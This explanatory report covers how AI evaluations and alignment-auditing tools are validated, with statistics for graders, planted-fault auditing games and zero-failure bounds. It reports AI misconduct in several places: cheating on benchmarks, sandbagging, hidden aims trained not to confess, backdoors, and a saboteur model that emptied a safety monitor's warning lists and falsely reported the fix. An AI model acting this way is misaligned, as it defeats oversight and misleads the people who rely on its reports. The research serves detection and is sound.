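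If the laboratory knows both error rates, it can calculate the true rate from the reported rate. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Here, the true rate is (0.078 − 0.05) ÷ 0.70 = 0.04. The laboratory learns both error rates from the sample of human-checked replies that the Network asks for.

A small sample is not enough when failures are rare, however. In 100 replies chosen at random, the laboratory would expect only four real failures. If the grader missed one of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate would run from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. The false-alarm rate matters just as much, because if it were really 7.8 percent rather than 5, a model that never fails could produce the same 78 marks. The laboratory can get more information from the same effort by having people read a larger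 share of the replies that look suspicious, then weighting the results to match the full set.

The Network also suggests using several graders or rubrics, and prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of human grades to correct an estimate made from many automated ones. If the grading model is replaced, the laboratory has to check the new one again, because it will have its own error rates. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups describe a test of housing recommendations in which the possible retirement of the grading model was a serious operational worry.

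### Separating bias from noise

The correction above assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate for every model, which is often false. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at UK AISI, cites evidence that language models used as graders tend to prefer their own answers and longer answers regardless of quality. It offers a statistical framework for finding such biases during the evaluation.

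The framework uses regression, a method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The outcome is the score, and the factors can include who graded the answer, which model wrote it, how long it was and which question it answered. In the simplest example, a researcher marks 100 answers from 1 to 10 and has an automated grader mark the same answers. The equation is:

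φ = β₀ + β₁X

Here φ is a position on a hidden continuous scale, which the model divides at estimated cut-off points into marks from 1 to 10. X is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, so the gap between them is 2β₁. The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for the gap as well as a best estimate. In the simulated data, the automated grader marked lower than the human, and the 95 percent range for the gap excluded zero. The researcher could rewrite the grader's instructions, or keep the grader and remember that it is strict.

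A real gap between two graders can be too small to matter. The researcher can set a band around zero, commonly −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale this kind of regression uses, and treat the graders as equivalent if the whole estimated range of the gap falls inside it.

The average gap can also hide a serious bias. Suppose a human gives models A and B an average of 6 each, while the automated grader gives A 7 and B 5. The grader's overall average is also 6, so a simple comparison finds no difference, even though the grader wrongly ranks A above B. Dubois and colleagues add a term for the combination of grader and model, which detects this bias. A similar term for grader and question can show whether disagreements follow a pattern. Averaging more grades reduces random noise, but it won't correct the error if the grader consistently misreads a certain kind of reply.

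The examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without measuring the bias of any real grader. The framework also compares the grader's marks with human marks. If the caseworker who marks the housing office's replies doesn't realise that a tenancy date can identify someone, a grader that agrees with the caseworker will make the same mistake.

### Reading the transcripts and reporting the result

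Even with a perfect grader, a score can be wrong because of something that happened during the run. The Network therefore tells evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. A model may have misread the instructions or put a correct answer in the wrong format. It may also have cheated, for example by searching for the benchmark's answers online or by disabling a check that it was failing. If the model mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, evaluators should report that alongside the score.

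The fair-housing groups likewise found that their automated scoring missed invented content and faults in the prompt templates. People found these problems when they audited the raw data. At a larger scale, a laboratory can use a language model to scan transcripts for such problems, but the scanner is another grader and needs its own check against human labels.

The report then has to make clear the limits of the result. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says members of the network agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty and write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. NIST's AI 800-3 covers the statistical models behind those estimates. Network members have not settled how flexible report templates should be, or how much to disclose when details of a test could help someone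 misuse a model.

A useful first line for the housing office might read: "In 500 text requests from callers with no right to the record, this version of the model disclosed it 12 times, as judged by a grader that misses about one disclosure in four." The office could act on that sentence, although it is less appealing than "97.6 percent safe".

### Contamination and blind data

Test items may leak into a model's training data, a problem called *contamination*. Developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. If the training data included the 500 requests and their ideal answers, the model could refuse all 500 from memory and still disclose a record in response to a new request. Training on the test's format alone can also raise a score.

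The usual remedy is to keep the items private. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory that takes this approach. Developers volunteer their models for testing on *blind* (previously unseen) data in a sequestered environment that NIST controls. The programme started in July 2026 and opened its evaluation period in August. Its first three tasks all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

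NIST plans to run the programme in four phases. In the first, it will accept only a very limited number of outside tests and models, according to ExecutiveGov. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that anyone whose model can work with the programme's interface may apply, and that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets.

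Blind data makes it harder for a model to score well from memory, but it doesn't fix an item that measures the wrong thing. A secret version of the multiple-choice privacy quiz would still test only whether a model knows the rule. Secrecy also doesn't lower a grader's 25 percent miss rate, and it can preserve mistakes because outsiders can't find errors in an answer key they aren't allowed to read.

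Private test items also become less useful over time. A laboratory that sends them to a model on the developer's own servers reveals the questions to the developer, even if not the answers. A developer that can submit repeated versions may also learn from the scores alone which changes help on the hidden test. Laboratories can limit both problems by running the model on their own machines, restricting the number of attempts and replacing the items regularly, but good new items cost money and each new set needs validating.

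### Three joint testing exercises

Chemists check a method by having several laboratories measure the same sample. If the results differ, either a laboratory has made a mistake or the method leaves too much to the user's judgment. The international network has published three joint exercises that use a similar approach.

The first was a pilot in November 2024, when the network was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes led it as a proof of concept before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. They tested one of Meta's open Llama models.

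Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise to find out whether test results change with the language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes introduced it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers English and nine other languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, and assesses the quality of refusals separately from whether the safeguards worked. This distinction mattered in Kiswahili, where models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

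The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its design and results. One strand, led by Singapore, used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools to test for leaks of sensitive information and for fraud. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, and people checked the judges' verdicts. The tests ran in nine languages.

In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40 percent of cases, which was slightly better overall than in the other languages. The best pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. In the earlier exercise, which tested conversations, the highest pass rates reached about 99 percent. UK AISI cautions that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the drop doesn't measure how much riskier agents are. The testers also gave the agents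 few guardrails in order to expose basic safety problems. Even so, a buyer who has seen only a chatbot's refusal score should not assume that an agent built on the same model will do as well.

The judges were poor substitutes for human annotators. One disagreed with them in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent, and in most languages the judges were more lenient. For example, if 60 of every 100 runs were unsafe and the first judge's 23 disagreements were all unsafe runs it had passed, it would count 37 failures instead of 60.

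Translation caused problems that an ordinary chatbot test would avoid, because agents use tools, and the testers had to decide whether to translate each tool's name, description and outputs. A badly translated tool could make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to safety, or leave it unable to do any harm. For the same reason, the annotators needed more than a pass or fail label. An agent that leaks nothing because it got confused halfway through passes the test, but that doesn't make it trustworthy. UK AISI recommends also recording qualities such as logical consistency and errors such as invented facts, defining categories of failure that don't overlap, and judging the steps an agent takes as well as the final outcome.

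The second strand, which UK AISI led, came closer to the chemists' method. Testers from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on the same two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They first checked that their set-ups matched, with ten attempts per task and the same limit on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an agent could process. Each then varied different settings. One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, although UK AISI warns that a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens.

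The transcripts also showed that the agents had run into faults in the testers' virtual machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were. This supports a lesson that UK AISI quotes from the earlier exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

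### Who ran the tests

Ten institutes can contribute to a report without all measuring the same thing. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to code what each member did in each exercise. This produced 29 records, one for each of the ten members in each of the three exercises, except that the United States was absent from the third.

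In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. For the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the annotation guide. Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third. The reports record no test runs by Kenya or Canada. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools.

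This weakens the exercises as evidence that different laboratories would reach the same result. When one institute runs the models and others annotate the outputs, the comparison tests whether people agree about the outputs, but it can't detect a fault in the single platform that produced them. The cybersecurity strand is better evidence, but it involved only three laboratories and two models.

The automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and Kenya, which annotated the Kiswahili results, had no control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this division of work caused the errors. They also relied entirely on documents, so an institute may have done unreported work, and Canada or Kenya may have chosen its role. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access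 to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. It would be simpler, and most useful for validation, to have a second institute rerun a sample of the tests from scratch.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network's document covers a fairly narrow kind of test. It leaves out propensity evaluations, safeguard testing (also called red-teaming), agents, how to build new evaluations and how to interpret results. The last omission is a problem for the housing office, which has to interpret a score before using it. NIST's draft does have a section on analysing and reporting results, and covers some matters specific to agents.

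More guidance is coming. The network plans to concentrate on agents next, and Singapore's institute has written about how to test whole systems instead of models alone. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). *Uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, compared with, say, an ordinary internet search. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft covers testing for an organisation's own needs.

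NIST's benchmark draft has also drawn objections from Princeton University researchers, who think it concentrates too much on accuracy and should treat reliability as a separate goal. They ran 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. They point out that two models can both succeed 70 percent of the time even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks on each run. An office could avoid giving the first model the tasks it fails, but it couldn't do this with the second. The researchers want evaluators to repeat every task, reword the instructions, introduce technical faults and record how serious each failure is. This would make testing more expensive, but with a single run per task, an office can't tell the two models apart.

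The fair-housing groups object that the draft lets evaluators leave out tests for discrimination. NFHA applied the draft to models that recommend homes to buyers and concluded that the most consequential choices come at the start, when the evaluator decides what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later step and never check for racial steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of the buyers' race. The groups want NIST to call for tests of discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment, to support new benchmarks for those areas, and to recommend human review and monitoring after launch.

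A general guide can't list the harms of every sector, as NIST could fairly reply, but it can at least require evaluators to explain why they left out a harm that the law already forbids. Without waiting for NIST, the housing office can send the same 500 requests again with the claimants' names changed and check whether the assistant protects some people's records less well than others'.

A smaller group, The Box Commons, asked NIST to address evaluations that lead to certification, since insurers and regulators increasingly rely on the results. When NIST released the draft, it said it did not plan to publish the comments, and it does not appear to have answered any of these objections in public.

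## How tools for finding misaligned behaviour are validated

The housing office knew which fault its 500 requests were meant to catch, and a caseworker could read any reply and judge whether it disclosed a record. Other faults are harder to test for. For example, the model behind the assistant might have learned during training to talk claimants out of appeals, but only claimants who seem unlikely to complain. If nobody in the office has thought of this, no test item will cover it. To find it, a laboratory would have to search the model for unwanted aims and habits without knowing in advance what they are. Researchers call such a search an *alignment audit*.

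An auditor may use software that tries thousands of conversations with a model, or a method for reading the model's internal activity. Like other evaluation tools, these need to be validated. A laboratory can check an automated grader against human verdicts on the same replies. But when an audit tool finds nothing in a real model, the laboratory has no verdict to compare that result with, because nobody, including the company that trained the model, knows what hidden aims it has.

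Asking a model about its aims doesn't settle whether it is misaligned, because a model that hides an aim could also lie about it, and an honest model may be wrong about what it would do. This gap between answers and conduct is also a problem for the privacy quiz. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that the gap is especially wide for agents, because an agent has to pick the relevant facts out of a mass of emails and files. They add that researchers don't yet understand the internals of models well enough to assess safety rigorously by examining them.

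### Planting a fault and looking for it

The main substitute for an answer key is a known-answer exercise, or *auditing game*. Researchers train a fault into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The faulty model is a positive control. Researchers call it a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. A full exercise goes like this:

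1. One team trains faults into some models and checks that the faults are really there.
2. It adds clean models for comparison.
3. A second team receives all the models without knowing which are which.
4. The second team investigates, with a fixed level of access and a time limit.
5. A referee compares its conclusions with the truth.

The *hit rate* is the share of faulty models that the investigators flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean models that they flag. An exercise must measure both, since a tool that flags every model has a perfect hit rate.

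*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at UK AISI that followed all five steps. The fault was *sandbagging*, which means doing worse on a test than the model can. The first team had to prove that each sandbagging model could score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task than it did in the test. A clean model had to score no more than five points below the model it came from. The first team could also give the models harmless oddities, so that the investigators couldn't simply flag whatever looked strange.

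The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. To win, their confidence that a model was sandbagging had to be at least 90 percent for every sandbagging model and no more than 50 percent for any clean one. The referee also scored how easily a reader could follow their evidence. A government laboratory would also need evidence that is easy to follow, since it has to convince officials and developers who didn't take part in the audit.

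The hit rate depends partly on how much access investigators have to the model, so a laboratory that can only chat with a model can't claim a rate that others achieved by training the model.

### What investigators have found so far

Anthropic researchers ran an influential early game in 2025, in which they gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing the automated system that scores answers during training. Three of four teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Because all four teams studied the same model, the result shows how well they handled one fault, not a general detection rate of 75 percent. The game also lacked the clean decoys that UK AISI later used, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

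People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but software can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated investigator that solved the same game in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

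AuditBench extends this approach to 56 faulty models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in four ways and trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct.

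The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which uses a second model to write many varied openings for the faulty model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Some tools lowered the success rate. One that pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty cut it to 22.3 percent, partly because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

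Even 58 percent is a generous estimate of how often a real audit would succeed. The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and it could still succeed if it was wrong nine times out of ten. Because all 56 models were faulty, AuditBench did not measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that had none.

An Anthropic exercise from January 2026 did include clean models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. Auditing software generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to classify the five models, and he classified all of them correctly.

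The software alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the software averaged thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other, vaguer misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. If a laboratory validated the software together with this researcher, the result would not apply to the software used alone.

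Three hits out of three are also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true hit rate as low as 29 percent. With only two clean models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 84 percent. The three targets were easy to detect because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (Taylor et al., 2025) reports on ten detection methods and concludes that current methods may be insufficient to detect sandbagging reliably. The more promising ones needed deeper access to the models than outside evaluators often get. Taylor and colleagues also point out that ten models, including those in a trial round, and one team of investigators are too few to estimate detection rates.

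### Planted faults and natural ones

All these results depend on the questionable assumption that finding a fault researchers planted deliberately is much like finding one that arose by accident in ordinary training. A planted fault might be easier to find, because researchers usually plant it by training a finished model intensively on one narrow thing, which can leave unusually clear traces inside the model.

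Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then tried four techniques for reading a quirk from a model's internal activity. How well a technique worked depended heavily on how they had planted the quirk. Quirks blended into the data of an ordinary training stage, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, were often harder to find.

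The models were very small by current standards, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the size of the effect may be different in a leading model. But a laboratory that tested its tool on only one kind of planted fault would not know whether that kind was easy to detect.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car. That training taught the models to answer only yes or no, and one of them gave no reasons even when asked. Questioning such a model will fail because of this damage, however good the questions are. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. One technique for reading internal activity improved most at identifying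 the rule where general ability recovered most.

They propose that researchers validate the faulty models before using them to validate anything else. The fault should appear when it is supposed to and not otherwise. The model should keep its knowledge and its ability to converse, and apart from the fault, its reasoning and internal activity should resemble those of the original model.

UK AISI suggests another reason why natural faults might be easier to find. Its experimental models didn't need to reason about when to deceive their testers, but a model that really meant to deceive them probably would, and that reasoning could give it away.

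Clean models also complicate validation, because researchers know only that they planted nothing in them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a US government programme on hidden backdoors, describes "natural trojans", false shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. Detectors in the programme often raised alarms on clean models with such flaws. These alarms were scored as errors, although a buyer might have wanted to know about some of the flaws.

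One reply to the objection is to plant faults in many different ways. This helps because success rates can vary widely between kinds of model. In AuditBench, averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest of the four kinds and 22.2 percent on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind best resembles a future leading model, so they advise testing tools on many. If a tool works on all of them, it probably doesn't depend on the traces of one training method, though it could still depend on something that all planted faults share.

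A more direct reply is to test the tool on known faults that arose naturally. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this after trying their method on planted faults. They train a model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and let only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished five faulty models from their fault-free counterparts, where ten prompting techniques had failed.

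They then used two public models with known natural faults. Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress after several rounds of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5 percent of the trainable parameters free to change, Qwen's false claims reached 64 percent of their level with all parameters free. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in Qwen.

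This is the best answer to the objection so far, although it covers only two natural faults. The auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before supplying examples of it, so the habit of discouraging appeals would stay hidden until somebody thought to look for it. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. More work of this kind also can't entirely remove a selection problem, because researchers can test a tool only on natural faults that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest.

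### What an alarm and a clean result mean

Suppose a tool has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, which would be very good by the standards above. A laboratory uses it on 1,000 models, and 50 of them, or 5 percent, have a hidden fault. (All these figures are invented.) The tool catches 40 of the 50 faulty models. It also raises an alarm on 95 of the 950 clean ones. Of the 135 alarms, only 40 are real, so a model that sets off the alarm has about a 30 percent chance of being faulty. The general formula is:

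chance of a fault after an alarm = (hit rate × share faulty) ÷ (hit rate × share faulty + false-alarm rate × share clean)

The other 865 models get a clean result, and 10 of them are faulty. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent, while an alarm raises it sixfold, to about 30 percent. A 30 percent chance is enough to justify having somebody read the transcripts, but not to justify announcing that the model is dangerous.

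Now suppose that the laboratory measured the 80 percent on planted faults, and the tool is worse at finding natural ones:

| Hit rate on natural faults | Faulty models caught, out of 50 | Total alarms | Chance of a fault after an alarm | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 25 | 120 | 21% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 15 | 110 | 14% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 5 | 100 | 5% | 5% |

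In the last row, the tool flags faulty and clean models equally often, so its results don't help distinguish them. The laboratory might not notice that the tool had gone from very good to worthless, because most of the alarms were false to begin with and the total falls only from 135 to 100. The laboratory could investigate every alarm and see that fewer were real, but it would then have to work out whether the tool was missing faults or there were fewer faults to find.

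The assumed 5 percent share of faulty models matters as much as the other two figures, and nobody knows the real share. If half the models were faulty, an alarm from the original tool would be right 89 percent of the time. Exercises tend to include many faulty models, because each model takes work to make and investigators learn little from a set with almost no faulty ones. The share of alarms that are right will therefore usually be much higher in an exercise than in real audits.

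A second tool can help. If the laboratory ran another tool with the same error rates on the 135 flagged models, and the two tools made their mistakes independently, about 77 percent of the models flagged by both would be faulty. However, the second tool would miss eight of the 40 faulty models. Independence is also a strong assumption, because an oddity in a clean model may well fool both tools. It is more plausible for tools that work in different ways, and the TrojAI evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one.

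### What a government laboratory could sign

No government body appears to have formally validated a tool for finding misaligned behaviour in AI models. UK AISI has published research on such tools, but none of its posts up to late October 2026 announces a formal validation.

TrojAI is the closest a government programme has come to validating such tools. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it to detect backdoors, and NIST ran much of the testing. NIST and its partners built sets of clean and backdoored models. They kept some of these secret, as NIST now does with its AITE test data, and ran the research teams' detectors on NIST's machines. A further held-back set helped show whether a detector had merely adapted to the test.

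A backdoor is a narrower target than a hidden aim, because it makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, but detection results still depended heavily on the models tested. In one round with language models, four teams' best detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. The evaluators then tried 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst-performing detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with a different task, detector performance had dropped only slightly. The programme scored research tools but did not certify them, and it left models of more than about seven billion parameters for future work.

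A government laboratory could run a similar exercise for alignment audits and sign a statement such as this (the numbers are invented): "In blind tests, version 2.1 of this tool, used for 40 hours per model with access to internal activity, found 41 of 50 faults planted by four methods in two model families. It also flagged 6 of 60 clean models." The laboratory should publish the faults and planting methods, or at least describe them, because the hit rate applies only to those cases. As with graders, a substantially changed tool or investigator would need new tests.

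The laboratory could not certify that a model has no hidden fault on the grounds that the tool found none. Even in the best row of the table, about one in 85 models with a clean result is faulty, and that figure assumes the tool finds natural faults as often as planted ones. It also assumes the model behaves the same during the audit as in use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. For the housing office's supplier, the laboratory could truthfully report that it had audited the model with this tool and found no fault, and attach the tool's record on the known cases.

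## How much a test without failures proves

The housing office's model refused all 500 requests for records. Even if the requests are realistic, the grader makes no mistakes and the model behaves as it would in use, the true harm rate may be higher than the measured rate of zero. A model that discloses a record once in 10,000 requests would probably also refuse 500 in a row. The usual formula for error bars misses this uncertainty because it divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of items. Since 500 identical scores have no spread, the error bars would have zero width.

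### The zero-failure bound

If a model's true harm rate is p, it gets through one trial without harm with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To put a limit on p, the laboratory finds the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p. Medical researchers call this approximation the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for trials in which no patient had the adverse effect. The guide warns that zero events do not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms.

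For 500 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.60 percent, or about one in 167. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates a bound of 0.57 percent, or one in 174, for a model that passes all of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. The 95 percent confidence means that a model with a harm rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95 percent of such tests. It doesn't mean that the tested model has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how common bad models were to begin with.

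If 200 people a week asked the office for records they had no right to see, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean more than one disclosure a week. The bound is higher if the grader misses some disclosures. If it misses one in four, the laboratory has to divide the bound by 0.75, which raises it to 0.8 percent.

A model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing all 520 prompts. Kaur uses the term *false certification* for a model that passes despite having the harm rate the test was meant to rule out. If a vendor made three attempts, each on fresh prompts, the same model would have a 93 percent chance of at least one clean run, so a laboratory that reports a clean run should also report how many runs came before it.

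To support the claim that the assistant discloses a record in fewer than one in a thousand unauthorised requests, the laboratory would need 2,995 trials without a failure. Even an assistant that disclosed a record in one in 10,000 such requests, a tenth of the limit, would fail this test about 26 percent of the time. The laboratory could allow one failure, but it would then need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

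### Likelihood ratios and sample sizes

A *likelihood ratio* measures how far a result should move someone's opinion. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis. Kaur compares a worrying harm rate with a rate half as large, because 50 percent is the reduction that safety reports most often claim.

Suppose a model's failure rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. It would complete 520 prompts without a failure 59 percent of the time at the higher rate and 77 percent of the time at the lower, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent, which is hardly a change. If the rates are instead 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the ratio is 0.07, and the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about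 7 percent.

Kaur calculates how many clean trials different claims need:

| Harm rate to rule out | Chance of passing 520 trials anyway | Clean trials to keep that chance below 5% | Clean trials to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

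A harm that is ten times rarer requires a test ten times larger. Kaur looked at eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to test for a harm rate of 1 percent, but none has the 2,995 needed for one in 1,000. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. A laboratory would need about 3,700 for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one has a harm rate of 0.5 percent and the other 1 percent.

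The shift in the odds that a regulator should demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator that starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should demand a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 trials without a failure at a harm rate of 1 percent, and about 92,000 at a rate of one in 10,000.

Kaur also argues that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a run with one failure. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, it is stronger by a factor of 1.4. At those rates the worse model would fail about five times and the better one two or three times, so a single failure also favours the better model. At rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, however, a single failure favours the worse model and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean run. A reproducible failure also shows that the model is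 capable of the harmful behaviour, while no number of clean trials can rule that capability out.

### Harms too rare for a benchmark

Kaur assumes that a laboratory could afford at most 100,000 independent trials. Even that many trials without a failure can't halve the odds for a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has measured the rates of catastrophic harms well, so Kaur does not claim that any particular one is that rare, but a laboratory can't assume that the rates are higher.

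Such rates matter because people use these models so much. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurred once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. That might be tolerable for most failures, but not for usable instructions for a biological weapon.

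Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not feasibly establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because it would take far too many tests. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same result. The RAND study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concludes that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

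### Why a good search can replace thousands of prompts

A fixed list of prompts is an inefficient way to look for a rare failure, because almost every trial would show no failure whether the model was good or bad. A skilled team that adapts its attack to the model's answers can search much more efficiently.

Suppose a team working for a fixed time succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or one ninth. Someone who started from even odds should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10 percent. A laboratory would need about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list to learn as much about a harm rate of one in 1,000.

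The evidence comes from the gap between the two success rates. A team that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones sounds just as skilled, but its failure is only two thirds as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one. Five failed campaigns by that team are slightly weaker evidence than one by the more discriminating team. Kaur objects to the *attack success rate*, a common measure in safety reports, because it usually gives only the success rate against unsafe models. In an alignment audit, the two rates are called the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

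As in an audit, the laboratory has to measure both the hit rate, using positive controls, and the false-alarm rate, using models known to be acceptable. Small numbers make these estimates rough. If the team succeeds against nine of ten positive controls, the 95 percent confidence interval for its hit rate runs from about 56 percent to almost 100. With a hit rate of 56 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a failed campaign would only halve the odds that the model has the problem being tested for. The estimated hit rate will also be too high if the target recognises the test and hides what the controls revealed.

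A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team sends. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the previous reply, the prompts depend on one another. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or a new random seed. Kaur expects the most likely misuse of the method to be counting each prompt as a separate trial.

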